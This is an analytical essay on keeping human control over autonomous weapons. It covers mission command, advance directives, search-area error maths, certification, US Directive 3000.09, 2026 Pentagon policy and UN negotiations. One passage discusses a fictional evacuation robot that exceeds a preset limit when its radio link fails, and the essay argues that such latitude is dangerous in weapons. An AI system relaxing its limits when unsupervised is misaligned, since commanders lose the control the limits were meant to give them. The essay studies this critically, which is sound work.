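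But operators don't always take the blame. Nobody faced discipline over the Tornado. One officer on the Vincennes received a censure for failing to verify what he told the captain, but the Secretary of Defense had it withdrawn. Militaries may punish the operator or excuse everyone, and either response can leave the training, displays and classification rules unchanged. Elish's point is strongest as a warning about design. Engineers shouldn't count an operator as a safety feature if they know the operator can't realistically intervene.

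Armies can meet a demand for human control by simply putting someone at the controls. Hawley writes that American air defences had to operate for about 20 years under "positive human control", which nobody ever clearly defined. Developers and commanders would declare the requirement met even if it meant little more than "a warm body at the system's control station".

Nominal control of this kind still ties up a trained person, delays every attack by however long that person takes to press the button, and may need a radio link that an enemy can jam. It catches only errors that are obvious at a glance. It can even make things worse, because a commander who believes that somebody is checking each target may accept a less reliable program or use it in a more crowded place.

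## Controlling robots through orders, limits and certification

An operator who approves whatever appears on the screen slows a robot down without making it safer. Several proposals aim to keep robots both fast and safe by having people decide beforehand what a robot may do, where it may do it and how well it must perform in tests, instead of approving each action. Supporters say that armies could then have both autonomy and control.

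### Automation and control as separate scales

*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) uses separate scales for how much the computer does and how much the person controls, so a design can be high on both. Automation is usually described on a single scale, where each step up gives more control to the machine and less to the person. In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank listed ten levels on such a scale, from a computer that offers no help to one that decides everything and ignores the human.

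A phone camera combines a high level of automation with a high level of human control. It adjusts the focus and aperture and compensates for shaking hands, while the user previews the picture and decides when to take it. If the camera focuses on a bush instead of the person behind it, the user can tap the person. An airbag gives the driver no such control, because it has to inflate before the driver can react. Shneiderman groups pacemakers and defensive weapons with airbags, and calls for very careful design, extensive testing and monitoring to make up for the missing control. Landmines are low on both automation and human control.

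People control some weapons more directly than others. With a drone that has target lock, the pilot chooses the target and software does the difficult flying. A ship's automatic gun can fire without a person ordering each shot.

Shneiderman's two scales show that more automation need not mean less control, but they don't show that every machine can have high levels of both. Someone using a camera has time to look and can delete a bad picture. Shneiderman's design principles call for actions that are rapid, incremental and reversible, but an explosion is neither incremental nor reversible. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) gives the example of trading algorithms that could destabilise a market before anyone can react, which makes the traders' authority meaningless. Shneiderman notes that market managers with good records can often repair such damage, but nobody can do the same after a missile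 strike.

It can also be hard to say who is in control. Some hospital pain pumps let patients give themselves morphine by squeezing a trigger. The pump then blocks further doses for six to ten minutes and caps the total over a few hours. The patient controls each dose, but the staff who set the limits in advance control how much harm a mistake can do, even when they are not in the room.

### Why command instead of control

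Hepworth and colleagues want armies to replace meaningful human control with meaningful human command. A commander would set the aim and the limits, and the machine would choose how to act within them.

Some writers define control as direct supervision by an operator who can intervene. They argue that this conflicts with autonomy because constant oversight needs a communication link that an enemy can attack, and gives up the speed that made the machine attractive. They find it "paradoxical" to deploy autonomous systems and then restrict them until the systems can do little alone. Armies also assign responsibility through command, so a general answers for a battle without directing each soldier's movements.

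The depth of the conflict depends on the definition of control. Article 36 counted limits on area and time as forms of control, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven did not require that anyone be able to step in during an attack. By their standards, much of what Hepworth and colleagues call command already counts as control. The proposal departs mainly from accounts that require a person to be able to intervene throughout.

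The model is mission command, which began in the Prussian army about 150 years ago and which most Western armies now say they follow. A commander explains the purpose of a mission, the result it should achieve and the risks that are acceptable, and subordinates work out how to do it. Suppose a captain has orders to seize a bridge so that the enemy can't reinforce a town. On arrival, the captain finds the bridge destroyed and enemy lorries crossing at a ford nearby. The captain knows the purpose of the order, and so blocks the ford instead. This works only if the commander trusts the captain's judgement and the captain trusts the commander to stand by a reasonable decision that turns out badly.

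The commander would tell the robot the purpose, the priorities, the limits and which events it must report. The robot would offer options and repeat the order back for confirmation, and it might divide the task among other robots. For this to work, engineers need a formal vocabulary that connects words such as "concealment" to things the robot can measure and do. An American research programme called Command of Robotic Systems has a similar goal. According to the U.S. Army's *Army Futures leveraging mission command for effective Soldier, robot teams*, it is meant to keep soldiers from having to spend most of their attention on operating robots.

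### An evacuation by robot

Hepworth and colleagues illustrate their idea with a fictional story. A soldier is unconscious and needs immediate surgery, but enemy air defences make it too dangerous to send an aircraft. The commander decides to use an autonomous ground vehicle, which proposes three routes: one that is fast but exposed, one that is partly covered, and one that is well hidden but slow and steep.

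The commander chooses the partly covered route and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed. If its risk of detection rises above normal limits, it must report back immediately. If a deviation would add more than 5% to the journey time, it must notify the commander and recommend what to do. Then things start to go wrong:

1. The ground is unusually dry and the vehicle raises dust. It slows down, which adds 2–3% to the journey, and reports the change.
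2. A fallen tree blocks the track. The way round adds 7%, so the vehicle sends a message to the commander.
3. The message doesn't get through. The vehicle takes the detour without waiting for an answer.
4. The commander receives the message when the vehicle is partway round, and approves the detour. The soldier reaches the hospital.

Hepworth and colleagues count this as a success, because the vehicle exceeded a limit to serve the mission's purpose, as a good lieutenant might. The breach was also small, since 5% of an hour's journey is three minutes and 7% is just over four.

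The story is less reassuring as a model for weapons, because the vehicle gained freedom when nobody could supervise it. That was sensible here, since waiting might have killed the soldier. But a drone ordered to destroy enemy vehicles within five square kilometres might find none, lose its link and extend the search to seven square kilometres because that serves the mission. Nobody would have considered who lives in the added area. A weapon's limits should stay the same or become tighter when the link fails.

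The vehicle in the story never uses force either. The story is a good case for letting a robot choose its route, which few people oppose.

### Intent, trust and punishment

Mission command was written with people in mind. Bunker (2020), in *Mission Command and Armed Robotic Systems Command and Control*, assessed how well it suits armed robots. As the Association of the United States Army summarises the paper, machines have no morals or emotions, "nor do they understand honor, integrity or self-sacrifice" (AUSA published it). Hepworth and colleagues went through Bunker's verdicts again and were more optimistic:

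| What mission command asks of a subordinate | Can a machine do it, according to Bunker? | According to Hepworth and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the commander and earn trust in return | It can't | It can't |
| Act on the commander's intent and on mission orders | Partly | It can |
| Share the commander's understanding of the task | Partly | Well enough for the commander to rely on it |
| Use initiative without overstepping | Partly | Inside set bounds |
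| Accept risk | It can | It can |

The case for these upgrades is weak because it relies heavily on the evacuation story, which describes what a capable machine would do without showing that any machine can do it. Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have measured only how well people understand robots. They write that the machine's own understanding is "neither measured, formalised, nor even defined".

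Language models can now restate a complicated order and make a plan from it, so the briefing in the story is believable. But a correct restatement covers only what somebody thought to mention. An officer who tells a captain to clear a road of enemy vehicles doesn't expect the captain to fire on an ambulance, and wouldn't think to forbid it.

A commander can trust a well-tested robot, but the robot can't trust the commander, and soldiers may forget this. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply vehicle that always follows the platoon sergeant because of a quirk in how its software weights familiar data. The soldiers start to treat it like the platoon's dog. Shneiderman objects to calling computers teammates at all. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, reports that researchers still disagree about this, and accepts the idea of collaboration only if people keep leadership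 and final authority.

A captain who ignores an order's limits can lose their rank or go to prison. That threat, along with the captain's conscience, helps make it safe to give captains so much freedom. A robot can't be punished, so when it exceeds its limits, only the people who designed, approved and released it can answer for the result. Hepworth and colleagues would hold the whole military unit accountable. This seems too vague, since no court can try a platoon's procedures. Someone has to answer for each of the limits, the software and the decision to release the robot.

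Whether command still counts as control depends on how firm the limits are, since limits that a robot may relax are only advice. A commander who understands a weapon well and sends it into a small, familiar area could satisfy Horowitz and Scharre, and probably Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven. Once the link is lost, the same commander would fail any definition that requires a chance to intervene. The evacuation vehicle also fits poorly with the list the chair of the UN expert group drew up in April 2026, which includes mission parameters that the system cannot significantly change.

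### Advance control directives

Devitt (2023), a philosopher and cognitive scientist, had already used the phrase "meaningful human command" for a much stricter arrangement. Some machines act too fast for people to follow, while others, such as an underwater vehicle crossing an ocean at a few knots, are so slow that people stop paying attention. Devitt therefore looked for a way to make responsible decisions before the machine sets out, and used the advance care directive as a model. Patients use these directives to refuse certain treatments, such as tube feeding, in case they later become unable to choose for themselves.

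Before a mission, the commander would work through simulations with lawyers, engineers and other experts. They would slow down fast systems and speed up slow ones, so that each decision came at a pace a person could judge. The commander would then sign an advance control directive, which would include:

- the machine's abilities and weaknesses, and the terrain and weather that suit it
- the missions it may carry out, and within what limits
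- the legal rules, and the commander's goals and attitude to risk
- which behaviour the manufacturer answers for and which the commander does
- safety procedures, and the records that the machine must keep

Hepworth and colleagues would give a robot a short order and let it work out the rest, while Devitt would give it a long one and allow no departures. Under such a directive, the evacuation vehicle could have taken its detour only if somebody had planned for a blocked road and a dead radio. Devitt argues that an army that considers a weapon justified should have to set out its reasons in this form, but doesn't argue that any particular weapon is acceptable.

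As Devitt acknowledges, a good deal of evidence suggests that advance care directives often fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because illnesses rarely develop as patients imagined. Battles are even harder to predict, because the enemy is trying to upset the plan. In Devitt's own military example, Goose Green in the Falklands War, a detailed plan with fixed phases nearly led to disaster for the British.

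Devitt answers that people can restrict a machine to a few functions, and that the machine won't later depart from what was agreed. This works for a torpedo sent to disable a ship, one of Devitt's less controversial examples, but less well for a drone that has to search a town.

The comparison is also weak because patients make these decisions about their own bodies, while a commander signs for what happens to other people, who have agreed to nothing. The requirement to be well informed applies better to commanders. If doctors mislead a patient, the patient's consent isn't valid. Devitt argues that a commander given only part of the relevant information likewise can't be morally responsible for what the machine does. Staff who leave failed tests out of a briefing would then take on that responsibility themselves.

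### Preset limits and a worked example

Orders and directives both depend on limits that people fix in advance. Schraagen's *Bounded Autonomy* describes two kinds of autonomy. People decide what the machine should do and within which constraints, and the machine has autonomy only within those constraints. Crews of ships' automatic guns already work this way, setting minimum and maximum values for features such as a target's speed and angle of approach. The gun will also destroy a friendly aircraft that falls within those values, so the safety of the limits depends on how well the crew knows what else might meet them.

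The effect of a limit on area is fairly easy to calculate. Jacques (2002), in *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis*, set out the mathematics for weapons that search a wide area by themselves. In simplified form:

**expected mistaken attacks = civilian vehicles per square kilometre × chance of mistaking each one × area searched**

Suppose, for illustration, that there are two civilian vehicles in each square kilometre and the weapon has a 1% chance of mistaking each for a target. If it searches 25 square kilometres, it will come across about 50 civilian vehicles, so the expected number of errors is 0.5. If it searches one square kilometre, the expected number is 0.02.

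| Area searched | Civilian vehicles per km² | Expected errors | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 km² | 2 | 0.5 | 39% |
| 1 km² | 2 | 0.02 | 2% |
| 1 km² | 20 | 0.2 | 18% |
| 1 km² | 50 | 0.5 | 39% |

The last column is 1 − e<sup>−x</sup>, where x is the expected number of errors. It is more useful for a drone with one warhead, because that drone can make only one mistaken attack. It is also a worst case, because a drone that finds a real target early will not encounter the remaining vehicles.

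The calculation assumes that vehicles are scattered at random, that the weapon examines each one once, and that the 1% applies equally to all of them. The last column also assumes that errors are independent, but in practice they often aren't. Two munitions flying the same path see the same lorry from the same side and may well both mistake it for a missile launcher. Jacques therefore advises planners to send munitions along different paths or from different directions.

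A limit on area gives much less protection if traffic increases. Jacques points out that searching for a missile launcher in a desert will cause far fewer mistaken attacks than searching for a command van around a motorway junction. In the example, 50 vehicles in a traffic jam make one square kilometre as dangerous as 25 square kilometres were before. A commander who counts the traffic on Monday but releases the weapon during an evacuation on Tuesday loses most of the limit's protection despite keeping to it.

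Time matters for the same reason, so a small area is little use without a short time limit. Suppose a drone circles over the one square kilometre, where there are two civilian vehicles at any moment and each takes two minutes to drive through. A new vehicle then arrives every minute, so the drone sees about 60 in an hour. The expected number of errors is 0.6, which is more than in a single pass over the whole 25 square kilometres.

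Tight limits on where a robot may search also make an army miss some targets. If an enemy launcher could be anywhere in an area of 25 square kilometres, a robot limited to one square kilometre has at most a 4% chance of finding it. The commander needs better scouting before such a small search is worth making.

Planners can also limit how readily a weapon attacks. *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions* (Kish, Jacques and Pachter, 2005) calculates how this affects both hits and mistaken attacks. In one example, a munition searches for a single target among about 25 objects that resemble it. At the setting most likely to hit the target, the munition hits it 53.5% of the time and attacks one of the other objects 31.8% of the time. Capping mistaken attacks at 20% lowers the chance of hitting the target to 48.3%, which means about 12 fewer mistaken attacks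 and five fewer hits per 100 missions.

They also let the setting change during the flight. With no cap on mistakes, the best strategy was to become steadily less selective, ending in what the paper calls a "go for broke" tactic. An expendable weapon gains nothing by saving its warhead, so near the end of its flight it may as well attack anything that could be the target. Engineers who reward a weapon only for hits might unintentionally produce this behaviour.

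### Certifying weapons instead of supervising attacks

In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019), Cummings proposes replacing the requirement that people control each attack with a requirement that they certify the weapons and their targets. The argument starts from two disasters in which people were in control throughout.

In April 1994, American fighter pilots over northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and killed all 26 people on board. One controller on a radar aircraft had given the helicopters permission to be there, but another on the same aircraft, who was talking to the fighters, didn't know. One investigation counted 130 human errors. In May 1999, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists. The intended target was a warehouse about 500 yards away, but the CIA had supplied the wrong coordinates.

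The fighter pilots had too little time to use their control well. In Belgrade, the important mistake came long before the bomber took off. Cummings concludes that people exercise the most meaningful control when they decide in advance which targets to attack and under what conditions.

Under this proposal, a senior official would certify that a target is legitimate, much as officials do now for planned strikes. The manufacturer and the armed forces would also have to prove in rigorous tests that the weapon identifies and attacks such targets better than people would in similar circumstances. The weapon would have to respect the rules of engagement and resist hacking. Cummings thinks the Tomahawk cruise missile already qualifies against fixed, well-mapped targets. If a weapon ever met the standard for moving targets, armies would be obliged to use it. Cummings also wants to abolish American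 arms makers' protection from liability for accidents on the battlefield, which would give them a financial reason to test properly.

People would therefore still choose targets but would stop supervising the weapon afterwards, which Cummings thinks they do badly anyway. But testing a weapon doesn't correct a mistaken choice of target. The bomb that hit the embassy in Belgrade went to the coordinates it was given, so a certified missile would have hit it too.

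Software that has learned to recognise objects from examples is harder to certify than a missile that follows a map. In 2019 Cummings described a program that could identify a school bus in a normal position but not in unusual ones, such as on its side. Overturned buses, which are rare on ordinary roads, are common in war. Vision software is much better now, so this example is weak evidence about current weapons. But testers still can't predict which unfamiliar sights will cause an error, even when the software's average score improves.

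An enemy will look for sights that mislead a robot. Devitt imagines a ground robot that reports 95% confidence that it has found an enemy lorry when it is looking at a set of cardboard wheels. The 95% describes how well the image matches what the software has learned, and someone cut out the cardboard to produce that match.

A weapon that keeps learning after it is tested is no longer the version that passed. Schraagen doubts that commanders would accept such a weapon, because they couldn't predict what it would do. An army can avoid this problem by freezing the software and testing every update, but a unit that changes its software every fortnight to keep up with enemy decoys doesn't have time to run thousands of realistic trials for each change.

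A usable certificate would probably have to be narrow. It might cover one version of the software, used against tanks in daylight on open ground with little civilian traffic. Someone would then have to check that conditions on the day matched, so certification would depend on preset limits and on a commander who took them seriously.

The standard of "better than people" is also hard to apply because armies rarely publish how often people get such decisions wrong. Certifiers would need to examine both the usual error rate and the worst plausible failure across a fleet.

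### Planning compared with a last-second veto

Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* argues that humans control an autonomous weapon through a long series of decisions, and that the operator's choice to stop an attack is only the last of them. Public debate tends to treat that last choice as the essence of human control. Engineers choose the training data and design the operator's display. Commanders decide where a weapon may operate, against what and for how long, and they make sure that units test it and train with it. Operators guide the weapon, watch it and can end its attack, but in some ways they have less control than the engineers and commanders.

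Commanders' limits can therefore matter more than a last-minute intervention. Operators are prone to automation bias and tiredness, and Cummings notes that even a fully attentive person takes about half a second to see a problem and react. The search example gives a rough idea of the difference. Suppose an operator, who sees everything the weapon proposes to attack, stops 80% of its mistakes:

| Arrangement | Expected errors with 2 vehicles per km² | Expected errors with 50 vehicles per km² |
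|---|---|---|
| 25 km², no operator | 0.5 | 12.5 |
| 25 km², with an operator | 0.1 | 2.5 |
| 1 km², no operator | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| 1 km², with an operator | 0.004 | 0.1 |

Reducing the area in which a weapon operates prevents more errors than adding a fairly good operator, but this advantage depends on the commander's forecast. If the commander expected two vehicles and 50 turn up, the small area is no longer safe, and only the operator can still intervene. The operator's veto is most valuable against changes that happen after the weapon is launched. Just Security accepts that commanders rarely know everything about how a system will perform or how its surroundings may change, and that no testing can predict every outcome.

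Mistakes made early also do more damage. An operator who misjudges one vehicle causes one wrongful attack, while the programmers who gave Patriot such broad criteria for an anti-radiation missile built the same weakness into every battery that used them. Just Security therefore recommends that lawyers be involved while engineers are still choosing data and designing tests, and that governments specify who exercises judgement, where and when. After a wrongful strike, investigators could then question the officer who set the area, the team that approved the software and the operator who had the chance to stop the strike, each about their own decision.

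## How governments weigh control against military advantage

### What American policy requires

Since 2012, the United States' Directive 3000.09 has set out who must review an autonomous weapon before it enters service. It bans no kind of weapon and doesn't require a person to approve each attack. It allows weapons that select people as targets, if senior officials agree. Garamone (2023) reports in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* that the Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023 to reflect new technology and changes in its own organisation, but left its core unchanged.

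The central rule in the Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to Just Security, American diplomats said in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level depends on where a weapon operates.

A more specific rule requires a weapon to complete its attack within the area and time its commander intended, or else break off or get further input from an operator. A drone that lost its link and widened its own search from five square kilometres to seven would break this rule. Operators must also be able to see the weapon's state and switch its functions off, and testers must try it under realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. On paper, then, the United States already combines preset limits with a form of certification.

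Three senior officials normally have to approve an autonomous weapon twice. Before formal development, they check that the design leaves room for human judgement and that lawyers have made a preliminary review. Before the weapon enters service, they check the test results, a full legal review and whether engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct bad behaviour. Many weapons are exempt, as these examples show:

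| Weapon | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that dives at a vehicle an operator has chosen | No | Semi-autonomous |
| Ship's automatic gun | No | Supervised defence against objects |
| Supervised gun that protects an uncrewed boat from drones | No | The same, for deployed robots |
| Drone that picks its own lorries within a set area | Yes, twice | Goes beyond defence |
| Automatic gun that fires at people approaching a base | Yes, twice | The exemption covers only objects |

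The deputy secretary of defence can waive the reviews when there is an urgent military need. Congress included a section on notification of these waivers in the 2026 defence act, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

### Whether the reviews have stopped anything

In March 2019, more than six years after Directive 3000.09 took effect, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had needed a senior review. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials later refused to discuss particular weapons. One said that the revised process had started but that secrecy rules limited what officials could say about it.

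There is no public evidence that the directive has ever stopped or delayed a weapon. It may still have influenced some designs, because a programme manager can avoid both reviews by leaving the choice of target to an operator. Just Security infers that the United States has not authorised any fully autonomous weapon for offensive use, though the Pentagon has never directly said so.

The Pentagon seems to apply its softer rules unevenly. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed,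 report shows* (2026). The office that helps teach these principles had filled three of its ten posts. Some of the projects were at an early stage and not all were weapons, so the survey doesn't prove that anyone broke Directive 3000.09. But the directive also requires monitoring after a weapon enters service, which the department needs staff to do.

### The order to update the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) calls for the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but it also requires military AI to be reliable and controllable, meaning that people can monitor and correct it. These two aims could easily conflict, and the memorandum doesn't specify which parts of the directive should change.

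The 90 days ran out on 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, though it may have finished one without releasing it. Until it releases one, outsiders can examine only the 2023 text.

Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, objected a week after the order. In a letter to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, he warned that a rushed update could cut testing short (Senator Gallego's office, 2026). Badly tested weapons might kill American or allied troops, or civilians in countries that host American forces. Those countries could respond by closing their bases and airspace, and an enemy might trick a weapon into causing such an accident to provoke that response.

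The case for human control is about military advantage as much as safety. American forces depend on bases abroad, so an accident there could weaken them more than a slower programme would if the host country withdrew its support. Gallego cites no case in which this happened, and Britain stayed in the Iraq war after a Patriot battery killed two of its airmen. An ally with less at stake in the war might react differently, particularly if the dead were its own civilians.

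Some senators want to put the rules into law, which a defence secretary could not rewrite. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would do this, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The bill would also require human supervision, a way to intervene or end an attack, records of how the weapon selected its targets, and a database of failures and near misses. It would bar AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon.

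A strict reading of the draft's supervision requirement would rule out a drone that hunts for vehicles while out of communications range, which the current directive allows with official approval. But the draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy, so the committee probably didn't intend such a strict reading. The office that would test the weapons also faces a proposed two-thirds budget cut.

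### Targeting without a person in the loop

The American military revised its doctrine on choosing targets in April 2026 without announcing it. Bloomberg reviewed the document, and NDTV carried the report under the title *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A new chapter describes an expected move from the current practice, in which a person initiates actions, to systems in which AI initiates them while people monitor. It adds that the speed of war and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

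The doctrine also warns officers not to rely too much on AI without human oversight, and commanders remain responsible for obeying the law of war. It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" for decisions made with AI but doesn't supply them.

A Pentagon official replied that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This doesn't contradict the new chapter, because the official was describing the present and the chapter is about the future. But no published American rule requires a person in the loop, so the Pentagon could drop the practice the official described without breaking the 2023 directive.

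### The dispute with Anthropic

In February 2026 the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, whose Claude model it used on classified networks. Anthropic wanted contractual limits on the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, while the Pentagon insisted on "any lawful use". The Pentagon then made an agreement with OpenAI that referred to existing policy on human control, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026).

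Anthropic's position combined two of the kinds of reluctance described earlier. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, held that the technology was not yet reliable enough, an objection that better technology could remove. The company also held that people should make the final decision to use force, and test results alone would not settle that question.

The Pentagon can reasonably argue that elected leaders and officers, not suppliers, should decide how the country fights. A commander also can't depend on a tool that a company might switch off during a battle. The June memorandum made this second argument policy by ordering agencies to ensure that no company can disable or block an AI system that the armed forces rely on.

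That is a good reason to stop a supplier from withdrawing a tool halfway through a war, but a weaker reason to object when a company states before signing what it will not sell. "Any lawful use" is also a loose limit, because Directive 3000.09 permits fully autonomous weapons after review and the Pentagon can change the directive. Depending on its wording, a contract that refers to existing policy may protect human control only as long as that policy does.

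### A command for autonomous warfare

Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* reports that a four-star officer will lead it and that it would join 11 existing combatant commands, the newest from 2019. The team setting it up plans to consult Congress about the command's powers by the end of December and to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027. A new combatant command needs legislation, but Vincent reports that the team expects Hegseth to delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't act.

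The plans suggest the Pentagon thinks that mostly slow purchasing and divided organisation are holding its robots back. Hegseth complained in the announcement that war was changing faster than "the process to support it". The command is supposed to bring scattered programmes together, buy cheap drones in large numbers and adapt them quickly. The armed services also had to receive instructions on career fields for robotics by 4 December, which might weaken the professional resistance that earlier drones met. None of these measures removes a human decision from an attack.

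### The argument from competition

People who want looser control often appeal to rivalry with Russia and China. The argument has three premises:

1. Rivals will accept no limits on autonomous weapons.
2. Limits slow down the side that keeps them.
3. The slower side loses wars.

If all three hold, a country that keeps its limits while others have none is choosing to lose.

Russian practice gives some support to the claim that rivals accept no limits. Ukrainian intelligence called the V2U drone an autonomous weapon, and the drone in the Zaporizhzhia attack seems to have picked its own target. Russia's diplomats are a little more accommodating, accepting human control in principle but no limit that other states could hold Russia to. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript, records their statement at a UN meeting in September 2026.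 They called human control an important element in obeying the law, but saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own form of control.

Much less is publicly known about how Chinese forces control their weapons. China told the same meeting that it supports continuing to develop rules under the CCW. In a 2022 working paper it proposed a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but defined them as lethal and indiscriminate weapons that act without any human involvement, learn while operating and cannot be stopped. Few armies would want such a weapon, so the ban would barely restrict China. However, China accepted at least one important principle in November 2024, when its president and the American president agreed that people should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons.

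In its memorandum, the White House claims that competitors use military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", but names no country and gives no examples. A Russian or Chinese planner could make the same complaint about the United States, which also opposes new binding rules, as ThePrint reported in March 2026. The United States cites rivals' advances in its new targeting doctrine as a reason for full autonomy. If rivals cite that doctrine to justify full autonomy of their own, each side will have encouraged the other to develop the weapons it fears.

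Limits on autonomy slow the side that keeps them, but how much varies widely. Requiring human approval barely affects a planned strike, but it prevents most of the mission for a drone that hunts moving vehicles beyond reliable communications. The American directive already exempts supervised defences, where seconds matter most, from senior review.

It is harder to show that slower decisions lose wars. Drones cause an estimated 70% of Russian casualties, The Straits Times reports, yet in most Ukrainian systems a person still picks the target. The drones' success seems to have come mainly from low prices, large numbers and quick adaptation. The Pentagon named its project to set up the new command after Agincourt, where English longbows defeated a larger French army in 1415, but Vincent points out that France went on to win the war.

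The argument from military competition is strongest for particular tasks, such as missile defence or strikes deep behind a front where communications are jammed. It doesn't justify dropping all limits on autonomy, because some limits give a rival almost no advantage.

### The case for mutual limits

Two rivals may both be better off with limits than without them, even if each would like to be the only one without. Suppose each ranks the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst):

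| One country's result | Rival keeps limits | Rival drops limits |
|---|---|---|
| Country keeps limits | 3 | 1 |
| Country drops limits | 4 | 2 |

Dropping the limits improves a country's result by one, whatever its rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both drop the limits and each gets 2 instead of the 3 it would get if both kept them. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

A treaty can help if a government that cheats is likely to lose what it gains. Suppose a government scores 4 if it cheats in secret, but only 2 if its rival finds out and drops its own limits too. If the chance of discovery is *p*, the cheating government can expect 4 − 2*p*, which is less than the 3 it would get from honest restraint only if *p* is above one half. The threshold depends on these made-up scores, but the example shows why verification matters.

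It is difficult to tell whether a weapon is operating autonomously. The only difference between a drone that waits for human approval and one that doesn't may be a software setting, which satellites cannot detect. Wreckage sometimes reveals more, as it did in Zaporizhzhia, but an army could encrypt the code to hide what its drones did.

The table may also overstate the benefit of dropping limits. If Gallego is right about friendly fire and lost bases, a country whose rival keeps its limits might do worse by dropping its own. Both countries would then do best by keeping their limits, and each would need only enough confidence that the other would do the same. Exchanging information and agreeing on what the rules mean could help build that confidence, even without inspectors.

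A country that limits its autonomous weapons unilaterally should choose limits it would want even if its rivals ignored them. Rigorous tests and firm boundaries on where a weapon may search for targets, for example, protect the country's own troops. A promise never to let a machine choose a target, however, would put it at the greatest disadvantage in a war against an enemy that had made no such promise.

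### From "meaningful human control" to "good faith"

In the UN talks, governments have fought over the same trade-off by disputing the wording of a draft. Some states found "meaningful human control" too demanding and others found it too vague. Since 2024 the chair's draft, known as the rolling text, has used "context-appropriate" instead. A November 2024 version would have prohibited the use of weapons that operate "without context-appropriate human control and judgement", according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

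The new adjective lets the amount of control vary. A ship's gun far out at sea may need only a crew that can switch it off, while a drone over a town may need someone to look at each target. This is close to the sliding scale that Amoroso and Tamburrini proposed, but without their list of weapons and conditions, so each army would decide for itself how much control a context requires.

The CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (18 December 2025) still treated context-appropriate human judgement and control as necessary. By then, the chair had moved the idea from the section on existing law to the one on duties specific to autonomous weapons, as Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* explains. The move had legal consequences because every state must provide human control now if existing law requires it, but if control is a special duty for these weapons, a state can argue that it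 owes nothing until it agrees to a new rule.

More than 70 states supported a binding standard of human control at the March 2026 session. The Lieber Institute reports that the American delegation refused even the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

The two phrases would lead to different judgements of the same event. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado acted in good faith, used their judgement and followed their training, so they might well have met the American standard. But they had almost nothing to check their screen against, so it is doubtful that they had meaningful control. "Judgement and care" describes how a person behaves, while "control" also depends on what the weapon and the organisation allow that person to do.

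The American delegation mainly argues that the law of war already requires human judgement about distinction, proportionality and precautions, and that no single threshold could suit every weapon. It also worries that a focus on technical control could distract from commanders' responsibility. Lawyers usually assess commanders by what they reasonably knew and decided, so the American wording fits existing law fairly well. But under that wording, a well-meaning officer can still have a weapon that nobody can correct. Directive 3000.09 goes beyond "good faith" by requiring usable controls, limits on area and time, and realistic tests.

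### The consensus text of September 2026

The paragraph on human judgement and control in the August 2026 draft of the experts' report included four specific measures. The ICRC (2026) valued the measures because they gave armed forces practical guidance. It wanted states to keep them and to add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a rule limiting all other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature.

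WILPF reported that a Belgian delegate warned at the March session against a "consensus spree" in which states deleted one paragraph after another. Something like this happened in the final week, when, Austria complained, a few delegations brought in fundamental changes at the last minute and important paragraphs were lost. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September and that the Dutch foreign minister announced the agreement of 128 states the next day.

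The adopted text requires control and human judgement to ensure that attacks comply with the law of armed conflict. As the chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented it to the members the following week, the text also specifies how people exercise both and lists relevant measures. Italy's delegate said they may do so directly or indirectly. A commander who sets limits in advance could therefore meet the requirement without anyone having to approve each attack.

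The chair, the American delegation and Turkey all used the phrase "control and human judgment" to describe the text, so this is probably the text's own wording, though France and Italy put the words in a different order. This word order avoids the phrase "human control", which the United States had rejected in March. The American delegation praised these paragraphs, which it probably would not have done if they had set a fixed threshold.

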